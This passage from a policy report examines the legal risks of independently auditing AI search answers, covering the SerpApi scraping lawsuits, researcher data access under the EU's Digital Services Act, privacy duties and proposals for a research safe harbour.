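On December 19, 2025, Google sued SerpApi, the company that supplied Aral and colleagues with 2.84 million search results. In its complaint, Google (2025) accused SerpApi of taking copyrighted content "at an astonishing scale". In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), wrote that SerpApi's bots also violated websites' and rightsholders' choices about who could use their content.

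Google based both of its claims on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), not on breach of contract. Congress passed the DMCA in 1998 with pirated DVDs and software in mind. One claim was for breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work, and the other was for providing a service that breaks such locks. A company that wins such a case can collect $200 to $2,500 for each violation without proving how much it lost.

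The access control in this case is SearchGuard, the anti-bot system that Google launched in January 2025. It sends a small test to an unfamiliar visitor's browser (PPC Land, 2026). An ordinary browser passes without the user noticing, while most automated programs fail. Google alleges that SerpApi disguised its programs as people and shared one browser's pass with other browsers that had never taken the test.

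Google had to show that SearchGuard controls access to a copyrighted work with the copyright owner's authority, and that SerpApi got around it. In the complaint, Google described its results as public information arranged by relevance. It said they "often" came with a Knowledge Panel, an information box that "may contain some copyrighted content".

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's whole complaint on July 20, 2026. She permanently rejected the claims about results pages that contain nothing under copyright, because SearchGuard isn't protecting a copyrighted work on those pages. The claims about copyrighted images in Knowledge Panels failed because Google had not alleged facts showing that the images' owners authorised SearchGuard. She allowed Google to try again on that point.

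Google filed an amended complaint against SerpApi on August 10. It dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*) and added details of its content licences (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). To show that content owners had given permission, Google cited its licence from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi replied that Google had not alleged that any of these four documents mentioned anti-bot technology. The only specific works in the complaint were a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth and a 1951 photograph of Willie Mays, and SerpApi argued that copyright no longer covered either.

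On November 9 the judge rejected all four and gave Google until November 30 to amend the complaint again. If Google missed the deadline, the court would dismiss the case with prejudice, barring Google from bringing the same claims again. It is unclear whether Google refiled.

The court decided only that Google had not alleged enough facts to support its claims. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that it did not rule that scraping Google is lawful. Some of the judge's other conclusions could hurt auditors. She found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention by describing disguised automated searches, and that a company can break the law by providing such a service without selling it. Xu and colleagues' crawler didn't solve CAPTCHAs, but it disguised itself as a person. A researcher who publishes the code for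 a crawler like this might be accused of supplying a tool for circumvention.

### Reddit's case

Reddit had already sued SerpApi in New York in October 2025. Its complaint (Reddit, 2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other scraping companies bypassed Google's controls to take Reddit posts from search results. The complaint also named Perplexity, an AI search company that used SerpApi's service. On July 31, 2026, eleven days after Google's first defeat, the court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims continue (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026).

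| | Google's suit, California | Reddit's suit, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a copyrighted work? | Not on every results page | Plausibly, in longer snippets of Reddit posts |
| Did the owners authorise SearchGuard? | Google has not alleged enough facts | Plausibly, through Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google |
| Did SerpApi circumvent it? | Plausibly | Plausibly, and so did Perplexity |
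| Outcome | Both complaints dismissed | Most DMCA claims continue |

The New York court attributed the difference to what the companies had alleged. In its first complaint, Google said only that it had licences, whereas Reddit described restrictions on use and a duty to protect its content. But Google later cited its licence from Reddit and lost again. The California judge therefore seems to require more direct evidence of the owners' permission than the New York court, which held that broad permission to control access was enough. Neither ruling binds the other court, and both courts took the allegations as true without testing them. Courts had already disagreed about who can sue under Section 1201 and what counts as circumvention, according to Jenner & Block's *Google’s Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201’s Expansive Reach*.

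In the Reddit ruling, the court found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, because it chose the parameters and ran the searches through SerpApi's tool. Academics who buy results pages also choose the searches, so they may not transfer the legal risk by paying a supplier.

At the minimum damages of $200 per search, Xu and colleagues' audit would cost $11.1 million and Aral and colleagues' would cost $568 million. By a similar calculation, SerpApi put the damages for its own searches at $7.06 trillion, which it presented as proof that Congress never intended the law to work this way. The real amount for an audit would be much smaller, because only searches that circumvented a lock on a copyrighted work would count. The DMCA also requires courts to waive damages for a nonprofit educational institution, but not for a newspaper, if the institution proves it had no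 reason to think it was breaking the law. The California orders make that easier to prove, while the New York ruling makes it harder.

Ignoring a written request not to crawl appears safer than defeating a test. In December 2025 another New York judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had circumvented robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner asks programs to avoid. The judge found that the publisher Ziff Davis had not plausibly alleged that the file controls access, according to Search Engine Journal.

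The text of an AI Overview is probably the safest part of the page to collect. US copyright requires a human author, so Google would struggle to claim copyright in sentences its model generated. However, an Overview can repeat passages that people wrote. The photographs and Reddit snippets on the same page carry more risk, which an auditor can reduce by publishing only the answers and their source URLs and showing full screenshots to reviewers privately.

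A 2019 EU directive requires member states to let research organisations copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, and contracts cannot override this right. The right does not cover a newspaper's audit in the same way, and a company can still take measures to keep its systems secure.

### Pressure on researchers

Companies can stop a study without winning a lawsuit. About 16,000 volunteers had installed a browser extension from New York University's Ad Observatory that collected the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers who ran it, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, which also cut off their access to Facebook's own research tools. Facebook said the extension violated its terms and collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. It cited its privacy settlement with the Federal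 Trade Commission, but an official at the agency replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, studied Instagram using data donated by about 1,500 volunteers from their feeds. It found that photographs of people showing more skin were more likely to appear there. In May 2021, Facebook told the group that the project broke Instagram's terms. AlgorithmWatch says the company threatened "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter, but Facebook denied threatening to sue. The group closed the project that July because it could not risk a legal fight with a company of that size. Data donation is technically harder to block than a crawler, but it depends on researchers whom a company can identify and pressure.

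In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech. X alleged breach of contract and a violation of the CFAA, and sought to recover advertising revenue it had lost after the reports. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 under a California law against suits that punish people for speaking on public matters. He wrote that the suit "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group that supports CCDH in the case.

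X appealed, arguing that its claims were about "data security", according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026, and has not yet ruled, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The Knight Institute, which supports CCDH, argues that companies should not be able to recover losses that come only from criticism through contract claims. The searches in an audit of AI answers cost the company little, but if it could also claim the business it lost when people read the results, auditors would face the largest claims over accurate, well-publicised audits.

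A victory in one court may not end the dispute. Media Matters reported that ads on X appeared beside extremist posts. X then pursued the group in several courts for 15 months before the group tried to bring the cases together in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking X's case in Ireland because Media Matters had waited too long. California's law against such suits doesn't apply in an Irish court.

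Governments can also put pressure on auditors. On December 23, 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner; Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed already lived in the United States as a permanent resident, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The five were better known for campaigning and regulation than for technical audits, but a European academic who studies American AI products could reasonably become more cautious if they live in the United States on a visa or need to attend conferences there.

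### Privacy duties when people donate searches

An auditor who writes the searches and runs them on a crawler collects little personal information, but donated searches can reveal an illness, a religion or a political opinion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives such information special protection. Researchers generally need either the donor's explicit consent or a specific legal basis for research, and they must collect no more than the study requires. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of an organisation's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

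Donors can consent for themselves but not for the people they look up. Someone may search for a neighbour's name together with a criminal charge. The regulation exempts researchers from notifying each such person if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must still protect the information. An extension can help by removing names on the donor's computer before sending anything.

Rerunning a donated search creates another risk, because it can send the donor's words to a new company. Pew, for example, passed its panel's searches to a scraping service. The clean-browser controls suggested earlier would also send every search to Google two more times. Consent forms should mention this, and auditors could leave out searches that contain names, addresses or phone numbers.

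The United States has no general federal privacy law, and university studies mostly follow research-ethics rules. A court can order researchers to hand over their data, which might include searches about abortion or drugs. Researchers running health-related studies can get a certificate of confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health, which lets them refuse most such demands. A study of what pregnant women read in AI Overviews would be a good candidate for one.

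Auditors also have to decide how long to keep what they collect, because a saved results page can preserve a post after its author deletes it. Part of Reddit's case is that scraping undermines its promise that people can delete their posts. The court took this seriously because users discuss subjects such as addiction and trauma on the site.

### Should researchers have a safe harbour?

A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed certain rules. The main argument for one is that a company's terms currently let it decide who may check its claims. Google disputed Oumi's questions, Common Sense Media's prompts and The Guardian's screenshots, but its terms prohibit the large automated tests that would best answer those objections.

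Some companies already promise not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies extend this promise to research on bias, misinformation and other harms, and stop suspending the accounts of researchers who follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues also suggested that independent reviewers or universities decide who qualifies, to keep companies from favouring friendly researchers.

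A voluntary promise not to sue auditors would be quick to introduce, but it would bind only the company that made it. If Google made one, Reddit could still bring a DMCA claim over its posts on the same page. The company could also withdraw the promise after an embarrassing study.

Legislation could solve both problems. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators first proposed in 2021 but Congress did not pass, would have protected journalists and researchers who scraped public information, used research accounts or collected donated data. To qualify, they would have had to study a matter of public concern, protect people's privacy and avoid materially burdening the platform.

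Officials have offered narrower protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't obviously cover a test of medical advice and cannot stop a private lawsuit. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions to the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks. In 2024 the Librarian declined to grant one for research on AI bias and other harmful output, after the US Copyright Office advised that account suspensions and terms of service were a bigger obstacle to such research than the DMCA. The SearchGuard cases have since given researchers better evidence for the next round in 2027. An exemption would cover breaking a lock but not supplying the tool to do it, so publishing a crawler's code could remain risky.

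Companies reasonably worry about abuse. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, told people that his app was for research, but passed data on up to 87 million Facebook users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A safe harbour that accepted anyone's claim to be a researcher would also attract commercial scrapers, but restricting it to universities would exclude the journalists and charities who found many of the errors described above. It would be better to base eligibility on what people do with the data, by requiring them to register the study beforehand, publish the results, and neither sell the data nor use it to build a competing product.

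The privacy objection is strong for social networks, where a scraper can collect millions of people's posts, and weaker for AI answers to searches that a researcher wrote. A safe harbour could allow automated collection of those answers and require separate approval for studies that use real people's searches.

The added traffic is the weakest objection to allowing audits. By the earlier calculation, estimating the rate of a one-in-10,000 danger would take about 1.8 million searches. Google handles about 13.7 billion searches a day, according to Novaknown, so the study would add about as much traffic as Google receives in 11 seconds. Google says SerpApi sends hundreds of millions of searches every day. A limit of two million searches per study would allow such an audit but be too low to be useful to a company that resells search results.

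## What access can regulators compel, and what has it yielded?

An outside auditor sees only what the search engine displays, and the company may sue over how the auditor collected that data. A regulator can order the company to hand over internal information. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also lets researchers apply for a company's internal data, but no researcher had obtained any this way by mid-September 2026.

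The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These services must assess their "systemic risks" every year, reduce them, pay for an independent audit, and give researchers access to data. Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Inaccuracy is not itself on the list, so a wrong answer counts only if it creates one of the listed risks, as bad medical advice could for public health.

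### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

Until August 2026, the only search engines with these duties were Google Search, with 364 million monthly users in the EU, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. On August 31 the Commission added ChatGPT. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of its search function, up from 120.4 million in October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the method behind them.

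Rijo gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the company four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027".

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from its training alone. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the duties will apply to the search function, although the decision does not appear to separate it from the rest of the product. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, OpenAI could leave every answer ChatGPT gave without searching out of its assessment, even though a user may not notice the difference.

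The public may have to wait until spring 2028 for OpenAI's first risk assessment if it follows the same timetable as the first services that the EU designated. Those services had a year to complete an audit and three more months to publish it with their risk assessment.

### What Google reports about AI Overviews

MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025) reports that Google sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching AI Overviews in Europe, and that the Commission was still reviewing it that August. Two months later, AlgorithmWatch wrote that it remained "mysterious" whether and how Google had assessed the risks.

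Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) explains how the company assesses risk each year. Google wrote 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm, and applied 39 of them to Search. It estimated each harm's severity and probability without safeguards, then the risk that remained with them. It gave severity more weight than probability, which is sensible for rare medical harms.

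Google gives AI Overviews about one page in a report of more than 150. It writes that the answers are "tightly grounded" in good web pages and that this makes hallucinations "very rare". It also describes filters, adversarial testing and human quality ratings, but its account of AI Overviews gives no error rate or test results.

Google's description of hallucinations as "very rare" is hard to compare with the 15% of answers that Oumi judged wrong in October 2025, because an answer that accurately repeats a web page's error is wrong but not a hallucination. Google could have cleared this up by defining "hallucination" and giving a number. It evidently can publish such figures, since elsewhere in the report it discloses that some automatic filters on its Discover news feed are right 73–90% of the time.

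Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that companies now consider generative AI across all kinds of harm in their risk reports. Google added the risks of people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not establish whether the companies keep anyone safe.

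Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which the audited company chooses and pays. The firm's fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Auditors sometimes contradict their clients. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks.

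These auditors check whether a company has met its legal duties, and the DSA sets no maximum error rate. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to recommendations on how the company assesses and reduces risks. The audited year ended on May 31, 2025, only about two months after AI Overviews launched in the first EU countries.

The audits could be much more useful for measuring AI answers. Article 37 gives the auditor access to all relevant data, so the auditor could draw a random sample of answers from Google's logs, have experts grade them, and publish the error rate. This would not require new legislation or a researcher's application, although the Commission might have to insist on it.

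### Public data

Article 40(12) of the DSA gives researchers access to data that anyone can see on a service. They apply directly to the company, and both universities and nonprofit groups can qualify. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and take only what they need to study systemic risks.

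The Commission has enforced this rule against X. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set low quotas and prohibited scraping. These failures accounted for €40 million of X's fine. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* says the decision establishes that a platform cannot use its contract terms to ban eligible researchers from scraping, and cannot reject them because of where they work. A researcher who qualifies under Article 40(12) is therefore in a better position than one who relies on American law alone.

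It is unclear how much this helps with AI answers. Anyone can collect a public post on X, but Google generates an AI Overview only when somebody searches, and may write it differently for the next person. Google could argue that this answer is not public data. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, an account of a conference talk, Bruns (2026) reports that the boundary between public and private data is still disputed. The most useful public access for an auditor would be permission to run an agreed number of automated searches without being blocked.

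### One application, from request to refusal

Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see. Researchers have been able to apply for it since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each EU country appoints to enforce the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision. For Google and OpenAI, that coordinator is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

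No application was known to have produced data, but DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one that failed. A research team applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. The team filed with the Dutch coordinator, and the Irish coordinator replied on February 19, 2026, about 80 working days later. The application had failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved its status, its independence from commercial interests or its data security. Two members had previously taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably does not fully explain the failure.

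If the team had passed, Coimisiún na Meán would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", a formal demand for specified data. A company then has 15 days to object, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to rule on the objection. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that the regulator may appoint an expert or mediator, and can end the access later if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

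Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reports that on September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, told a conference on search engines that none had been approved. The Commission has therefore had little opportunity to punish a company for refusing to hand over internal data.

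At least one application concerns AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a request the group sent to the German coordinator in the first week. The group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on September 4 that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its access, but Weller's statement twelve days later suggests the group was still waiting. Even if the request succeeds, the data would only show what people click and could not be used to measure how often the answers are wrong.

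Search researchers also have to request data they have never seen. The rules require companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. Outsiders also know less about search engines' internal data than about social networks'. Each company requires a separate application, so comparing Google, Bing and ChatGPT would take three.

### What a regulator learned by asking

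National regulators have had slightly more success. In October 2025 an association of Italian newspaper publishers complained about AI Overviews to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. AGCOM asked Google how it forms and checks the answers and ranks the sources. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026) records that Google disputed the regulator's power to demand this information but replied "in a spirit of loyal cooperation and good faith" (in translation).

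Google told AGCOM that whether an AI Overview appears depends partly on the user's location, account type and age, and that answers may vary with personalisation. If visitors without an account are eligible for fewer or different answers, the rate at which a logged-out crawler triggers AI Overviews won't match the public's. Google also mentioned human and automated checks, but AGCOM's published decision contains no results from them.

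AGCOM was not satisfied and, on April 29, 2026, asked the Commission to examine whether AI Overviews and AI Mode comply with the DSA, as Germany's regulator had done. Both cases began with complaints from the press and are mainly about lost traffic and media pluralism. The Commission's separate antitrust investigation, described in SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), concerns Google's use of publishers' material, so none of the three cases is primarily about accuracy.

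### The data auditors need

Four kinds of data would answer most of the questions that outsiders have had to leave open:

| Data | What it would settle | A modest version |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of searches with the answers shown | How often answers are wrong, unsupported or biased | 10,000 answers per quarter, with date, country, language, device and citations |
| Exposure counts | Whether a bad answer reached ten people or a million | For searches the auditor submits, the number of times an answer appeared, in broad bands |
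| Trigger rules | Which subjects and users get no answers | Weekly trigger rates by subject, and a list of restricted subjects |
| Change log | Why answers improved or got worse | Dates of new models, policy changes and removals for particular searches |

The sample matters most. With 10,000 randomly chosen answers, an estimated error rate of about 9% would very probably be within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate, and nobody would have to argue about whether SimpleQA or trending searches represent what people actually search for. Measuring rare dangers would still require a much larger sample.

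Exposure counts would show how many people read the liver-test answers before Google removed them, and whether people other than journalists search for hot-dog-eating reporters. A change log could show when Google began answering Covid questions. It would also help auditors tell a new model from a narrow fix, which they otherwise have to infer from secret samples and paraphrases.

A company that draws its own sample could leave out the worst answers. To prevent this, it could first give the regulator a hash of its complete log for the week, and the regulator would then choose at random which entries to inspect. Volunteers with browser extensions could provide another check, because every answer they saw should be in the log. If the company had deleted 1% of all answers, 500 independently collected ones would have about a 99% chance of including at least one that was missing:

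1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

### Privacy and trade secrets

People have been identified from search logs, so the privacy objection is serious. But auditors don't need anyone's search history. A random sample of 10,000 searches from hundreds of millions of users would rarely include two by the same person, so it would be hard to build a profile. Researchers could also grade the answers inside a secure system that lets them export totals but not individual searches.

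The EU has already addressed this problem for a different purpose. On July 16, 2026, the Commission ordered Google to begin sharing anonymised search data in January 2027 with rival search engines, including chatbots that search the web. It issued the order under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology companies (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

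Google had offered such a dataset since 2024, but it included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words over the previous 13 months. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this threshold removed almost every rare search and that the data was four and a half months old on average when it arrived.

The new method checks each word or name in a search separately and drops the search if fewer than 50 people used any one of them in the past year, according to *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* by Ted, a privacy researcher whom the Commission paid to help design the scheme. An unusual combination of common symptoms could therefore stay in the data, unlike in ORCAS. The method also removes user identifiers and exact times, and replaces precise locations with large regions. Recipients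 must pass an independent audit before they receive any data, keep it in a separate system and delete it after 13 months.

Auditors would still lose the longest 5% of searches in each language, which the method drops and which are the most likely to bring up an AI answer. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also complained in its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) that the draft order did not make clear whether Google had to share the AI answers themselves. Recipients may use the data only to improve their own search engines, so a researcher would still have to apply under the DSA. But Google will find it harder to argue that a privacy-protected sample is impossible once it produces something similar for its competitors every day.

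Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold some things. If Google published the exact rules for triggering an answer or choosing sources, marketers and propagandists would use them. A vetted researcher could see the rules under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions, or Google could release the change log after a few months. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the answers themselves, because Google has already shown each one to a member of the public.

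### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act covers search engines, and the regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from them and require them to run a test while it watches. But the law is about illegal content and material that harms children, so an ordinary medical error would usually fall outside it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write rules that would force online services to give data to researchers, but this power has no effect until ministers use it. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) argued in September that the data had become harder to get just as the need for independent evidence was growing. Boutopoulou works for a publicly funded taskforce on data access that focuses on social media rather than search.

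The United States has no general law that gives researchers access to a search engine's internal data. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions, and in September 2025 it used this power to ask Alphabet, OpenAI and five others how they test their chatbots' effects on children. The agency sees the replies, but the public may get only a summary. Also that month, the judge in the antitrust case *US v. Google* ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. As in Europe, the required sharing is meant to help rival companies and doesn't give auditors direct access to the data.

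### Does liability encourage measurement?

A company may also have to account for its answers in court. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). A search engine that links to a false page can argue that someone else wrote it, but that defence is harder to make when the company's own model wrote the statement. US law protects online services from liability for information that others provide, but whether this protection covers AI answers is unsettled.

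Liability gives Google a reason to find errors before the people harmed by them do. But a record of known errors is evidence for anyone who sues, so a company might test less, send the results through its lawyers to keep them confidential, or resist outside audits.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what a claimant has to prove. A company that is liable only for errors it knew about has a reason not to look for them, but if it is liable regardless, measuring errors costs it less than leaving them to be discovered in court. Even then, lawsuits mostly come from people or businesses that can show an answer harmed them. Google might therefore withhold AI answers about named people but leave its medical answers unchanged, since a patient who took the wrong dose may never connect the mistake to a search.

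Lawmakers could reduce the incentive for secrecy by requiring companies to report error rates and barring claimants from using those reports as evidence. American law has a similar rule for air crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on the cause of an accident, but nobody can use its report in a lawsuit for damages. Victims of a wrong AI answer could still sue with other evidence, such as a saved copy of the answer.
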